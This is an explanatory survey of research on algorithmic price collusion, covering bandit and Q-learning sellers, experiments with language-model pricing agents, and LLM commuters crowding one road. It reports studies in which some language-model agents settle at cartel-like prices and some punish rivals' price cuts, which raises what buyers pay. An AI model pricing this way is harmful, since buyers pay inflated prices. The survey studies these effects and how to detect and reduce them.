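Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Each earns 22.2 a day at the competitive price of 3.33 and 25 a day at the joint monopoly price of 5. Each seller tries several prices and records its own sales, without knowing this formula or looking at the other's price.

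| Price tried | Sales if the rival tries the same price | Profit | Sales if the rival stays at 5 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 7 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 3 | 18 |

If the sellers raise and lower their prices together, each loses only one sale for every dollar it adds, because its rival's price has gone up too. Each infers that its demand is 10 − p and that its best price is therefore 5. Further tests confirm this as long as the sellers keep changing their prices together. Yet a seller that cut its price to 3.75 while the other stayed at 5 would earn 28.1 instead of 25. Neither seller has threatened the other or intended to keep prices high.

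If the two sellers' tests are unrelated, each correctly measures that it loses two sales for every dollar it adds to its price. A seller whose rival charges 5 on average then infers a demand of 15 − 2p and charges 3.75. The rival then infers 13.75 − 2p and charges 3.44. Prices keep falling to the competitive price of 3.33, so sellers can reach it even if they ignore each other.

Most cases lie somewhere between. Let k be the amount by which the rival's price typically differs when a seller's own price is 1 higher. Each seller then sees a loss of 2 − k sales per dollar, and two identical sellers settle at

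p = 10 / (3 − k)

This gives 3.33 for k = 0, 4 for k = 0.5 and 5 for k = 1. If the prices tend to move in opposite directions, k is negative and both sellers charge less than the competitive price. The outcome depends on the k that the algorithms' own tests produce.

### UCB sellers and noisy sales

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulate such sellers in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*. Their sellers use UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which in its basic form scores each price by

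average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price. The seller charges whichever price has the highest score. If profits lie between 0 and 1, then after 10,000 rounds the second term, the bonus for prices tried less often, is 0.06 for a price tried 5,000 times and 0.43 for one tried 100 times. The bonus of a neglected price keeps growing, so the seller eventually tries it again. A monopolist that used this rule would find its best price.

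UCB makes random choices only to break ties, so two copies with identical records behave identically. Suppose two sellers using UCB can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 0.6 if both charge the high price and 0.4 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.8 and the other earns 0.1. Each seller first tries each price once. If they try the prices in the same order, both record 0.6 for the high price and 0.4 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0.1 for the high price and 0.8 for the low one. Either way their records match, so they charge the same price in round 3 and in every later round.

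From then on, neither seller undercuts the other. Each seller's average approaches 0.6 for the high price and 0.4 for the low price, so the high price looks better. The growing bonus makes both sellers retry the low price now and then, but always at the same time. Hansen and colleagues prove that in any two-price market of this kind without noise, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

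Random swings in demand can make the two sellers' records differ. If one seller earns well at the low price while the other earns poorly, they retry it at different times and discover that undercutting is profitable. To see how much noise this takes, Hansen and colleagues simulated a market with 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00, a competitive price of $0.40 and a monopoly price of $0.80. They ran each setting 500 times, with two million rounds per run, and measured prices over the last 1,000 rounds. The noise below is the range of the random error in each profit reading. For comparison, a seller's true profit at the monopoly price is 0.19.

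| Noise | Median price | Price index | Runs in which the two prices were within a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | $0.47 | 0.18 | 3% |
| ±2.5 | $0.48 | 0.20 | 7% |
| ±1 | $0.64 | 0.60 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | $0.70 | 0.75 | 54% |
| ±0.1 | $0.75 | 0.88 | 69% |

With the least noise, each seller earned 81% of what it could have earned against its rival's actual prices, compared with 95% with the most noise. Charging high prices was therefore a mistake for each seller individually, but both made it and both profited. The same pattern appeared with a different demand formula and with another bandit algorithm, the Gittins index, which also gives each price a score.

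Some researchers use "collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome among pricing algorithms, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) does. These sellers do not fit the narrower definition of tacit collusion, because neither can see the other's price cuts and respond to them.

### A tournament of seven standard learners

UCB is unusual in this respect. Bichler and colleagues had seven standard algorithms compete in 28 markets, one for each possible pair, including each algorithm against a copy of itself. The sellers offered identical goods, which cost them 0.10 per unit, and chose from 21 prices up to 0.36. The cheaper seller served all 1,000 units of demand. Each market ran for ten million periods with ten random seeds.

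Three of the algorithms learned only from their own profits: UCB, Exp3 and a bandit version of Blum and Mansour's method for low swap regret. A fourth algorithm was PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning method. The other three used the rival's price to calculate what each of their own possible prices would have earned.

In 25 of the 28 markets, the final price was within two price steps of cost, where the single-round equilibria lie. The other three ended higher on an index that runs from 0 at cost to 1 at the highest permitted price: UCB against itself at 0.93, PPO against weighted fictitious play at 0.46, and UCB against PPO at 0.25. Weighted fictitious play chooses the best reply to a forecast based on the rival's recent prices.

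The result for the two UCB sellers fits Hansen and colleagues' explanation, because this market has no demand noise and both sellers follow the same rule for trying prices. The result was also far from an equilibrium. If each seller had switched to the best single price against the other's, their gains would have added up to 217, in a market where a monopolist earns 260. In five of the seven markets that included a UCB seller, the price ended near cost, so prices usually stayed high only when UCB faced a copy of itself.

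With even one seller that used its rival's price, prices settled near cost in a median of 50,000 periods instead of about 600,000. With two copies of the Blum–Mansour method, this took about four million periods. Sellers may miss profitable price cuts more often in markets with differentiated goods than they did in the tournament, because the gain from undercutting is smaller and easier to overlook.

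### Independent tests with outdated estimates

Sellers can become synchronized even if each tests prices at random times. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. They study Q-learning sellers without memory, which keep one estimate per price and so cannot learn to punish. In each round, a seller picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise charges the price with the higher estimate.

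In one version of the game, restated as a choice between two prices, each seller earns 3.6 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts earns 3.8 and leaves its rival with 1.8. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges. While both charge the high price, occasional tests show them that the low price earns more. One seller switches to it, and the other soon follows. Both now earn about 2 a round, and because they update their estimates of the low price's earnings nearly every round, those estimates fall quickly. They rarely try the high price, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both were charging it. Before long the high price looks better to both, and they return to it.

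Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this can persist if the sellers explore too little. Let g be half of what each seller earns when both charge the high price, so g = 1.8 in this example. In an approximation with very small updates and identical starting estimates, sellers always end up preferring the low price if

ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 the threshold is 0.67, so the sellers would have to choose at random two thirds of the time to reach it. For g = 1.1, where joint high prices bring little extra profit, the threshold is below 0.10. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. If coupling occurs with g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the formulas imply that the sellers prefer the high price about 99% of the time.

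Hansen and colleagues seem to contradict this. When they replaced UCB with a rule that tests a random price in 1% of rounds and otherwise charges the price with the highest average profit, the median price was $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. This is probably because their sellers update estimates differently from the Q-learners. The Q-learners move an estimate by the same fraction at each trial, so estimates for rarely used prices lag behind. A plain average moves much further per trial when there have been few trials, so estimates for rarely and often used prices adjust at roughly the same speed. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling disappears when all estimates adjust at the same speed, and also when sellers learn what the prices they did not choose would have earned.

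Randomness does not help if both sellers follow the same timetable. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gives an example in which each seller charges the high price with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd ones. Suppose each earns 0.9 if both charge the high price and 0.3 if both charge the low one, while a seller that undercuts its rival earns 1 and the rival earns nothing. The low price pays more in every round. But the sellers mostly use it in odd rounds, when the rival is also more likely to charge it, so it earns an average of 0.66, compared with 0.74 for the high price. An algorithm that compares these averages would wrongly favour the high price.

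### Sellers that fit a demand line

Many firms estimate a demand curve instead of keeping a separate score for each price. Revenue managers had conjectured that a model without competitors might still capture the effects of competition. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt tested this idea in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (2015). In their test, two sellers each repeatedly fit a straight line to their own prices and sales, then charge the best price for that line.

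Hansen and colleagues summarise the results as depending on what the sellers already know. In the market with demand 10 − 2p + r, a seller that knows it loses two sales for each dollar it adds to its price has to estimate only the overall level of demand. It treats the rival's average price as part of that level. Both sellers then reach 3.33. If each seller instead knows the 10 and estimates only the slope, they don't stay at that price. When both charge 3.33, each sells 6.67 units, concludes that its demand is 10 − p, and raises its price to 5. If the sellers have to estimate both numbers, the final prices depend on where they start and may be above or below the competitive level.

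*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) adds deliberate price tests and random noise in demand to that model. Two or more sellers face linear demand in which each seller's own price affects its sales more than all its rivals' prices combined. In every period, each seller fits a line to its past data, calculates the best price and adds a small random change, independent of the other sellers' changes. An "oblivious" seller leaves rivals' prices out of the fit, and an "informed" seller includes them.

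The results depend on how much the sellers keep exploring, measured by

J_n = Σ (p_m − p̄_n)²

where the sum runs over the first n periods, p_m is the seller's price in period m and p̄_n is its average price. If J_n grows too slowly, random demand shocks permanently distort the estimates. To avoid this, J_n has to grow faster than log n × log log n. If it does so but still grows more slowly than n, by a margin slightly larger than (log n)², Wu and Zeevi prove that each oblivious seller's average price converges. But it can converge to any of a continuum of values, depending on chance. The formula 10/(3 − k) shows why, since nothing in the market determines k. In the paper's simulations, most pairs with the same exploration schedule finished above the competitive price, while pairs with clearly different schedules clustered around it.

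A seller that explores much more than its rivals has an advantage, because its own price changes are so much larger than theirs that any shared movement barely affects its estimates. It therefore learns the true slope and sets the best reply to their average prices. The others generally keep earning less than they would with their best replies. Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers will therefore try to out-explore one another until they are all testing prices at a constant rate.

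At that rate, oblivious sellers do reach the competitive price, apart from their random changes. The proof requires exploration to be strong relative to the feedback between the sellers' errors. This condition is probably much too strict, since prices still converged in 18 simulated markets that missed it by a factor of ten to a hundred. The permanent tests cost each seller the effect of its price on its own demand, multiplied by the variance of the random changes. In the market with demand 10 − 2p + r, changes drawn evenly from −0.5 to +0.5 would cost 2 × 1/12, or 0.17 a day, which is less than 1% of profit.

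### Noise, rivals' prices and the seller's own interest

Noise is an unreliable remedy because it also makes learning harder. When Hansen and colleagues let one owner price both products, the median price under the heaviest noise was $0.66 instead of the correct $0.80. They do not know how much noise is enough to prevent correlated tests in general. They also leave open what happens when sellers change their prices at different times, which would be closer to most real markets.

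Including the rival's price in the demand estimate addresses the cause of the problem. A seller with data on both prices can tell that it loses two sales for each dollar it adds to its price and gains one for each dollar its rival adds, provided the two prices do not always move together. Wu and Zeevi prove that informed sellers reach the competitive price even as their tests gradually fade out, so they avoid the permanent cost of testing. The proof covers markets where all sellers are informed and, under stricter conditions, markets that also contain oblivious sellers. Copying a rival's price has the opposite effect. When one of Hansen and colleagues' sellers immediately matched the other's price, both charged about what a single owner of the two products would have charged. Q-learners that see rivals' prices can also learn to punish price cuts.

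Wu and Zeevi conclude that each seller should choose to be informed whatever its rivals do. An informed seller earns the competitive profit in the long run, while an oblivious one earns slightly less because it has to keep testing. Their comparison leaves out the money a seller may have to spend to gather rivals' prices.

The comparison also assumes that oblivious sellers explore forever. Two sellers whose tests have faded out might instead have settled at a price of 5, each earning 25 a day. If one of them starts to account for its rival's price, it can charge 3.75 and earn 28.1 a day until the rival adjusts. Once both reach 3.33, each earns 22.2. The seller that switches thus earns 3.1 more a day at first and 2.8 less afterwards than if it had not switched. An impatient principal, or one with a slow rival, would still gain from switching, but a patient one with a quick rival would not.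 Hansen and colleagues warn that sellers may have a joint incentive to be "willfully misspecified", meaning that they leave rivals out of their models on purpose.

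## Experiments with language-model agents that set prices

A Q-learning seller may need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn how to price, but a language-model agent needs no training in the market because its model was already trained on a great deal of text about prices, costs and competitors. In laboratory markets, pairs of such agents have reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. How high prices go depends on the wording of the prompt, the data the agents receive and the rivals they face. Prices can also stay high even when no seller would punish a price cut.

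### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The model has no memory between calls, so each agent gets a new prompt in each of 300 periods. The prompt contains the agent's goal, the cost of a unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and up to 100 periods of data on the agent's own price, sales and profit and on its rival's price. It also contains two short files that the agent wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. The prompt omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a computer program. The agent writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. The agents can communicate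 only through their prices.

The researchers first checked whether a model could price sensibly as a monopolist. Of five models they tried around the end of 2023, only GPT-4 could. It found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had the files, but in only 6 when the researchers erased both files after every period.

The main experiment compared two prompts that both tell the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore many pricing strategies. The first also tells it to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second invites risky or aggressive tests and says that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

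With the second prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the first, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and the sellers' total profit came close to the monopoly profit. The remark about sales gave the agents no new information, because when the researchers asked whether undercutting usually raises sales, agents with either prompt said yes in all 20 trials. The wording must have changed what the agents paid attention to. When agents with different prompts competed, both still priced above the competitive level, but the agent with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

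Wording had a similar effect in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Agents bid nearly the full value of the item when they were reminded that higher bids win more often, and each earned an average of 0.6% of that value per auction. When they were reminded instead that lower bids cost less, they often bid well below the item's value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of it.

Experiments with more recent models have reproduced the pricing result, though not always as strongly. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt charged an average price of 1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price was above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

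### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high partly because they expected retaliation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the first prompt wrote about 60% of the 221.

To test whether concern about price wars affects prices, the researchers went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. When the researchers inserted plans to undercut the rival instead, prices fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the plans must have mattered. Fear of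 price wars seems to be one cause of the high prices, but the effect is modest, and the experiment does not show that this fear is the main cause.

When a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, an agent's price was about 1 cent lower in the next with the first prompt, and about 0.2 cents lower with the second. The researchers interpret this as a mild form of reward and punishment. But a seller that cares only about current profit would also lower its price when its rival becomes cheaper, so the pattern does not by itself show punishment.

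### Sellers that differ from each other

Real competitors are unlikely to use identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a simple model to predict which differences matter. Two sellers charge a high price until one of them cuts to the competitive price, and from then on both charge the competitive price forever. Let H be a seller's profit while both prices are high, D its profit in the period when it alone cuts, and N its profit at the competitive price. Cutting does not pay if the seller's discount factor δ satisfies

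δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − N)

In the coffee example, each brand earns 36 a day at the monopoly price of 7. A brand that drops to 5 earns 40 for one day and 32 a day afterwards, so δ must be at least (40 − 36)/(40 − 32) = 0.5. Both sellers must meet this condition. A seller that cares only about today has a δ of 0, so it fails the condition.

If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the condition becomes

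δ ≥ (D − H) / (D − H + ρ(H − N))

For the coffee brands, the minimum δ rises to 0.67 if the rival notices half of all cuts and to 0.91 if it notices one in ten. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough to keep its price high. The model therefore predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is short-sighted or cannot see its rival's prices.

Keppo and colleagues then tested agents that ran on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted ones a discount factor of 0. They ran each combination ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

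| Sellers | Final price | Rise over 1.47 | Price index | Periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 | 141 |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 | 151 |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% | 1.00 | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 0.42 | 542 |
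| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% | 0.26 | Did not settle |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 | 458 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 | Did not settle |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 | Did not settle |

For markets that did not settle, the final price is the lowest one in period 1,000, averaged over the runs.

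The percentages understate how high prices were in the larger markets because they all use the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The price index in the table uses the correct benchmarks for each number of sellers. By that measure, three agents reached the monopoly price. Extra competitors helped buyers once there were four or more sellers, but even with five, the cheapest seller charged well above the competitive price.

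The predictions about patience and data were right about the direction of the effects but not the level of prices. Under the model's condition, high prices should not last when one seller is short-sighted, yet prices were 10% above the competitive level of 1.47. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The most profitable single-period reply to 1.65 is about 1.55, which is still above the competitive level. Part of the rise therefore needs no threat of punishment, because one seller's high price makes it profitable for the other to charge more too.

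The market with the Q-learners never settled because the language-model agent tried to hold its price steady while the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. Keppo and colleagues suggest that mixing different kinds of algorithm could protect buyers. But the Q-learner had trained with another Q-learner, and Calvano and colleagues found that trained Q-learners also lost most of their profit gain when they met Q-learners they had not trained with. The market may therefore have failed to settle because the Q-learner's rival was unfamiliar, not because it was a different type of algorithm.

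Tests with another model, GPT-5-mini, showed effects in the same directions, but the prices were stranger. Two patient agents settled at 2.31, well above the monopoly price. At that price, nearly two thirds of customers buy nothing, and each seller earns only about 7% more than at the competitive price. Two short-sighted agents settled at 1.05, barely above cost, although charging about 1.33 against such a rival would have maximized immediate profit.

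### Changing what the agent sees

The software around the model can matter as much as the prompt. Bichler and colleagues compared two setups. In the first, as in the original experiment, the agent reads a raw list of past periods that includes its rival's prices, then chooses one price each period. In the second, the agent reads a summary of the profits its own prices have earned. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and the software uses these probabilities to draw prices until the next update. The second setup costs much less to run because it calls the model less often.

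When the sellers offered identical goods, two agents with the first arrangement kept prices high, and buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade. Two agents with the second arrangement moved close to the competitive price, and buyers received 95%.

To find out which differences were responsible, the researchers started from the first arrangement in a market with differentiated goods and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agent had to choose from 21 prices or assign probabilities to them. Shortening the raw history did not lower prices either. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the raw history with a summary cut the price index roughly in half, and doing both lowered it further. The index was 0.13 with the complete second arrangement. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects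 is more certain than their size.

These results agree with Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices fall when one agent cannot see its rival's prices. But limiting information does not always produce competition. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent using the first arrangement with one that read summaries and updated its probabilities every period. The goods were identical and cost 0.10, and the highest permitted price was 0.36.

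When the two agents could see each other's prices, the first charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. The second charged the same price in two thirds of those periods and one step less in the rest, when it won every sale. The second agent earned 66% of the joint profit, and buyers paid 0.356 on average.

When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The first agent alternated between a high price and brief cuts to win sales. The average price fell to 0.26, still far above cost, and the second agent earned 71% of the profit. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest, because one agent sets a high price that either agent can then profitably undercut. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the experiments don't show how often these outcomes occur.

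The second arrangement keeps prices lower, but its user can still do well. An agent that updated its probabilities every 25 periods took 71% to 72% of the joint profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learners, including UCB and Exp3, mainly by undercutting them while they were still exploring. Rivals that learn faster are harder to beat. In a 300-period test, an agent with the first arrangement earned only 29% of the profit against an algorithm that used its rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

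### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing a Q-learner to cut its price. Language-model agents are harder to test this way because they may choose different prices in identical circumstances.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) deal with this by copying a running market, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will determine its future choices. They force a seller in one copy to change its price for a single period, then let both copies continue and compare the other seller's prices between them.

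Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the researchers cut the first seller's price to 1.63 in one of the two copies. If the second seller then charges 1.63 in that copy and 1.81 in the other, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, its response is 0.

A seller that only maximises current profit would also lower its price when a rival does. In the coffee market, a brand's most profitable price is (15 + its rival's price)/4, so it falls by 25 cents for every dollar the rival cuts. In the market that Tran and Yu used, this ordinary response is between 0.29 and 0.44 of the rival's cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. They count a response as punishment only if it is larger than the ordinary response, and they also check whether the rival gained from its cut over the following periods.

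They validated the test on agents with no reason to collude and on sellers known to punish price cuts. The first group, used as placebos, included agents told to care only about the current period and agents whose training ignored the later effects of each price. In the second group, Q-learners had a response of 1.30, and language-model agents instructed to punish price cuts had a response of 1.72. The price cut lost money in both cases.

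Another check was to multiply all costs and prices by ten, as if the market had switched to a smaller currency unit. This should not change the price index if the agents respond to the market itself. A change suggests they are reacting to the particular numbers in the prompt.

| Sellers | Price index | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.1 | 0.00 | Yes |
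| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against its own copies | 0.06 | 0.00 | Unclear |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that often cuts its price | 1.16 | 1.00 | No |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 1.86 | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted only | 0.13 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 1.23 | 1.01 | Unclear |

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The table gives one training run for each type of rival, and every test pairs the model with a copy of itself. After training against its own copies, the model charged cost plus 0.50 whatever its rival did. That happens to be close to the competitive price when the cost is 1, but when costs and prices were ten times as high, the model still added only 0.50 and so charged far too little.

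The next two training partners were a rival that copied the model's last price and a rival that often cut its own price. Against the first, the model learned not to undercut, because the rival would match any cut one period later. Against the second, it learned to match the cuts. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both versions charged 2.00, twice their cost, and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so the two markets could not be told apart by prices and profits alone. They differed in how the versions responded to a 10% price cut. The first version ignored the cut, which earned the cutting seller an extra 39% of one period's competitive profit. The second matched the cut in full, and the cutting seller lost 18%.

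The punishment was also weak. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and only four of nine training runs against the price-cutting rival produced agents that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. A full price war would have stopped that rival from cutting, but the model never learned to start one on its own. To match a cut, it only had to repeat a number in its prompt, whereas a price war required a much lower price that did not appear there. It tried such a price only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to start price wars in 49 of 50 runs, though with thirty times as much experience. When the researchers forced price wars into the model's training, it learned them, but used them mostly in situations like those it had practised in.

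Among nine prompted agents in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. Its response to price cuts was 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller that maximises current profit, and it did not respond in the same way when told to care only about the current period. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. For most of the other models, multiplying costs and prices by ten changed the price index. An agent's written reasoning is not enough to predict how it will price.

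The results also weaken one part of the original evidence from GPT-4. Tran and Yu gave gpt-oss-20b the same kind of prompt but told it to consider only the current period. Its prices followed its rival's about twice as strongly as the GPT-4 agents' prices did under the first prompt, although it had no reason to punish its rival. This doesn't affect the experiment with inserted plans, and Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4.

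A high price does not show that the agents are enforcing it by punishing price cuts. An agent may prefer round numbers, misunderstand demand or fear punishment that its rival would never carry out. In a simulated securities market, Tran and Yu found that Q-learners limited their trading much as a cartel would, but did not react when one of them traded more. They limited it because noise during learning had made larger trades look unprofitable.

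The test forces a change for only one period, so it could miss a seller that punishes only repeated cuts. It also works only in a market that researchers can copy, so an investigator would have to rebuild a real seller's market in a simulation.

### Models that lead and models that follow

If high prices do not always depend on punishment, differences in how models behave may matter more. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market of four sellers. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table measures profit gain as Calvano and colleagues did.

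| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

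The GPT sellers earned less than the competitive profit because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers also charged too much, staying at their opening price of 3.00 and each earning less than half of the competitive profit.

Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 periods and rarely changed them afterward. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to hold prices up while its rivals settled a few cents below it and took more of the sales. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. After period 30, a Gemini seller that was newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, so rivals risked little by undercutting it. Lee compares this with an older economic theory of price leadership,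 in which the leader gives up sales to keep the price high and the followers benefit.

An agent that leads on price does not always end up worse off. In a typical run of the two-model market that Keppo and colleagues studied, the larger model held its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed it. The smaller model then settled near 1.80, and the larger one moved to 1.75 and took the bigger share of sales.

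These experiments give little support to the idea that using different models is enough to keep prices down. In Lee's experiment, the average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each model had a much lower gain than the average single-model market, but that difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

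An agent's share of the profit can also change with the model's settings. Bichler and colleagues paired two GPT-5.6 Terra agents, one with a raw history and one with a summary. Without reasoning, both charged the highest permitted price and split the profit equally. With reasoning on, prices stayed almost as high, but the agent with the raw history took 96% of the profit. In a similar run with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with the summary took 86%.

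## Experiments with language-model agents that share roads and servers

Agents that share a road or a server do best when their choices differ, because two commuters who choose the same road, for instance, both lose time. This differs from pricing, where two sellers both gain if they charge the same high price. Making different choices is hard for copies of one model that read the same messages. In two 2026 experiments, such agents left a road or a server almost empty, although each of them could have gained by using it.

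### Fifty commuters and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If a share x of the agents takes a road, the trip on that road lasts 20 + 80x minutes. An even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes. For any other split, the average trip over both roads is

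60 + 160(x − 0.5)²

so it approaches 100 minutes when nearly everyone picks the same road.

Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Its prompt contained the rules, its own road and travel time for each of the last five days, a traffic broadcast, and a request to consider how other drivers might respond. The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten runs for each.

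| Broadcast | Average trip | Average share on the busier road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 98% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 73% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | 63% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes | 97% |

Independent coin flips would have averaged 60.8 minutes, which is better than any of the four.

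Without a broadcast, the agents swung from one road to the other. In one run, 29 of them were on the slower road on the second day. All 29 switched the next day, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. After that, almost everyone switched roads every morning, much like the fast-learning trucks in the theory of cycles. Travel times and tips made the swings smaller.

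With the warning, the swings stopped and most agents stayed on one road. When 47 agents take one road and 3 take the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and would arrive in 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes.

### Why the empty road stays empty

This state is not a Nash equilibrium, since 47 agents could each gain by moving. It persists because all of them read the same forecast of a rush to the empty road. Nearly all avoid that road at the same time, so the rush doesn't happen. The next day's broadcast names the same road again and repeats the forecast.

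Experience did little to correct this. In groups of 20, agents switched roads after a slow day only 3% of the time, and the few that had reached the fast road almost always returned to the slow one the next day. The agents' regret was higher than in the daily swings. Always using the other road would have saved most of them about 69 minutes a day, compared with about 36 minutes each for always using one road during the swings. An algorithm with vanishing regret could not continue this pattern indefinitely, but all ten runs were still in it on day 100.

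The pattern ended quickly after the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times on day 31. That day, at least 96% of the agents chose the road that had been less crowded, which only moved the jam, but a few days later the average trip had fallen to between 67 and 74 minutes. Adding travel times to the warning instead of replacing it helped much less, leaving the average at 86 minutes. Adding them to the tip alone raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents then followed the tip.

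Warning only some of the agents worked surprisingly well. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose yesterday's less crowded road, compared with about 4% of agents that get the warning. If a share s gets the warning and everyone keeps these habits, that road attracts

0.70(1 − s) + 0.04s

of the agents, which is half of them when s is about 0.30. In groups of 20, warning five agents and showing the rest travel times gave an average trip of 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody got the warning and 95 when everyone did.

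### Other models, and people

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved away from the recommended road after the warning, but their groups never got stuck on one road. The warning added only about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Both models already tended to avoid the recommended road without the warning.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. It cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But groups of the newer GPT-6 Luna froze in all ten runs at its default reasoning setting, including five with the tip alone. They did not freeze in any run with reasoning switched off.

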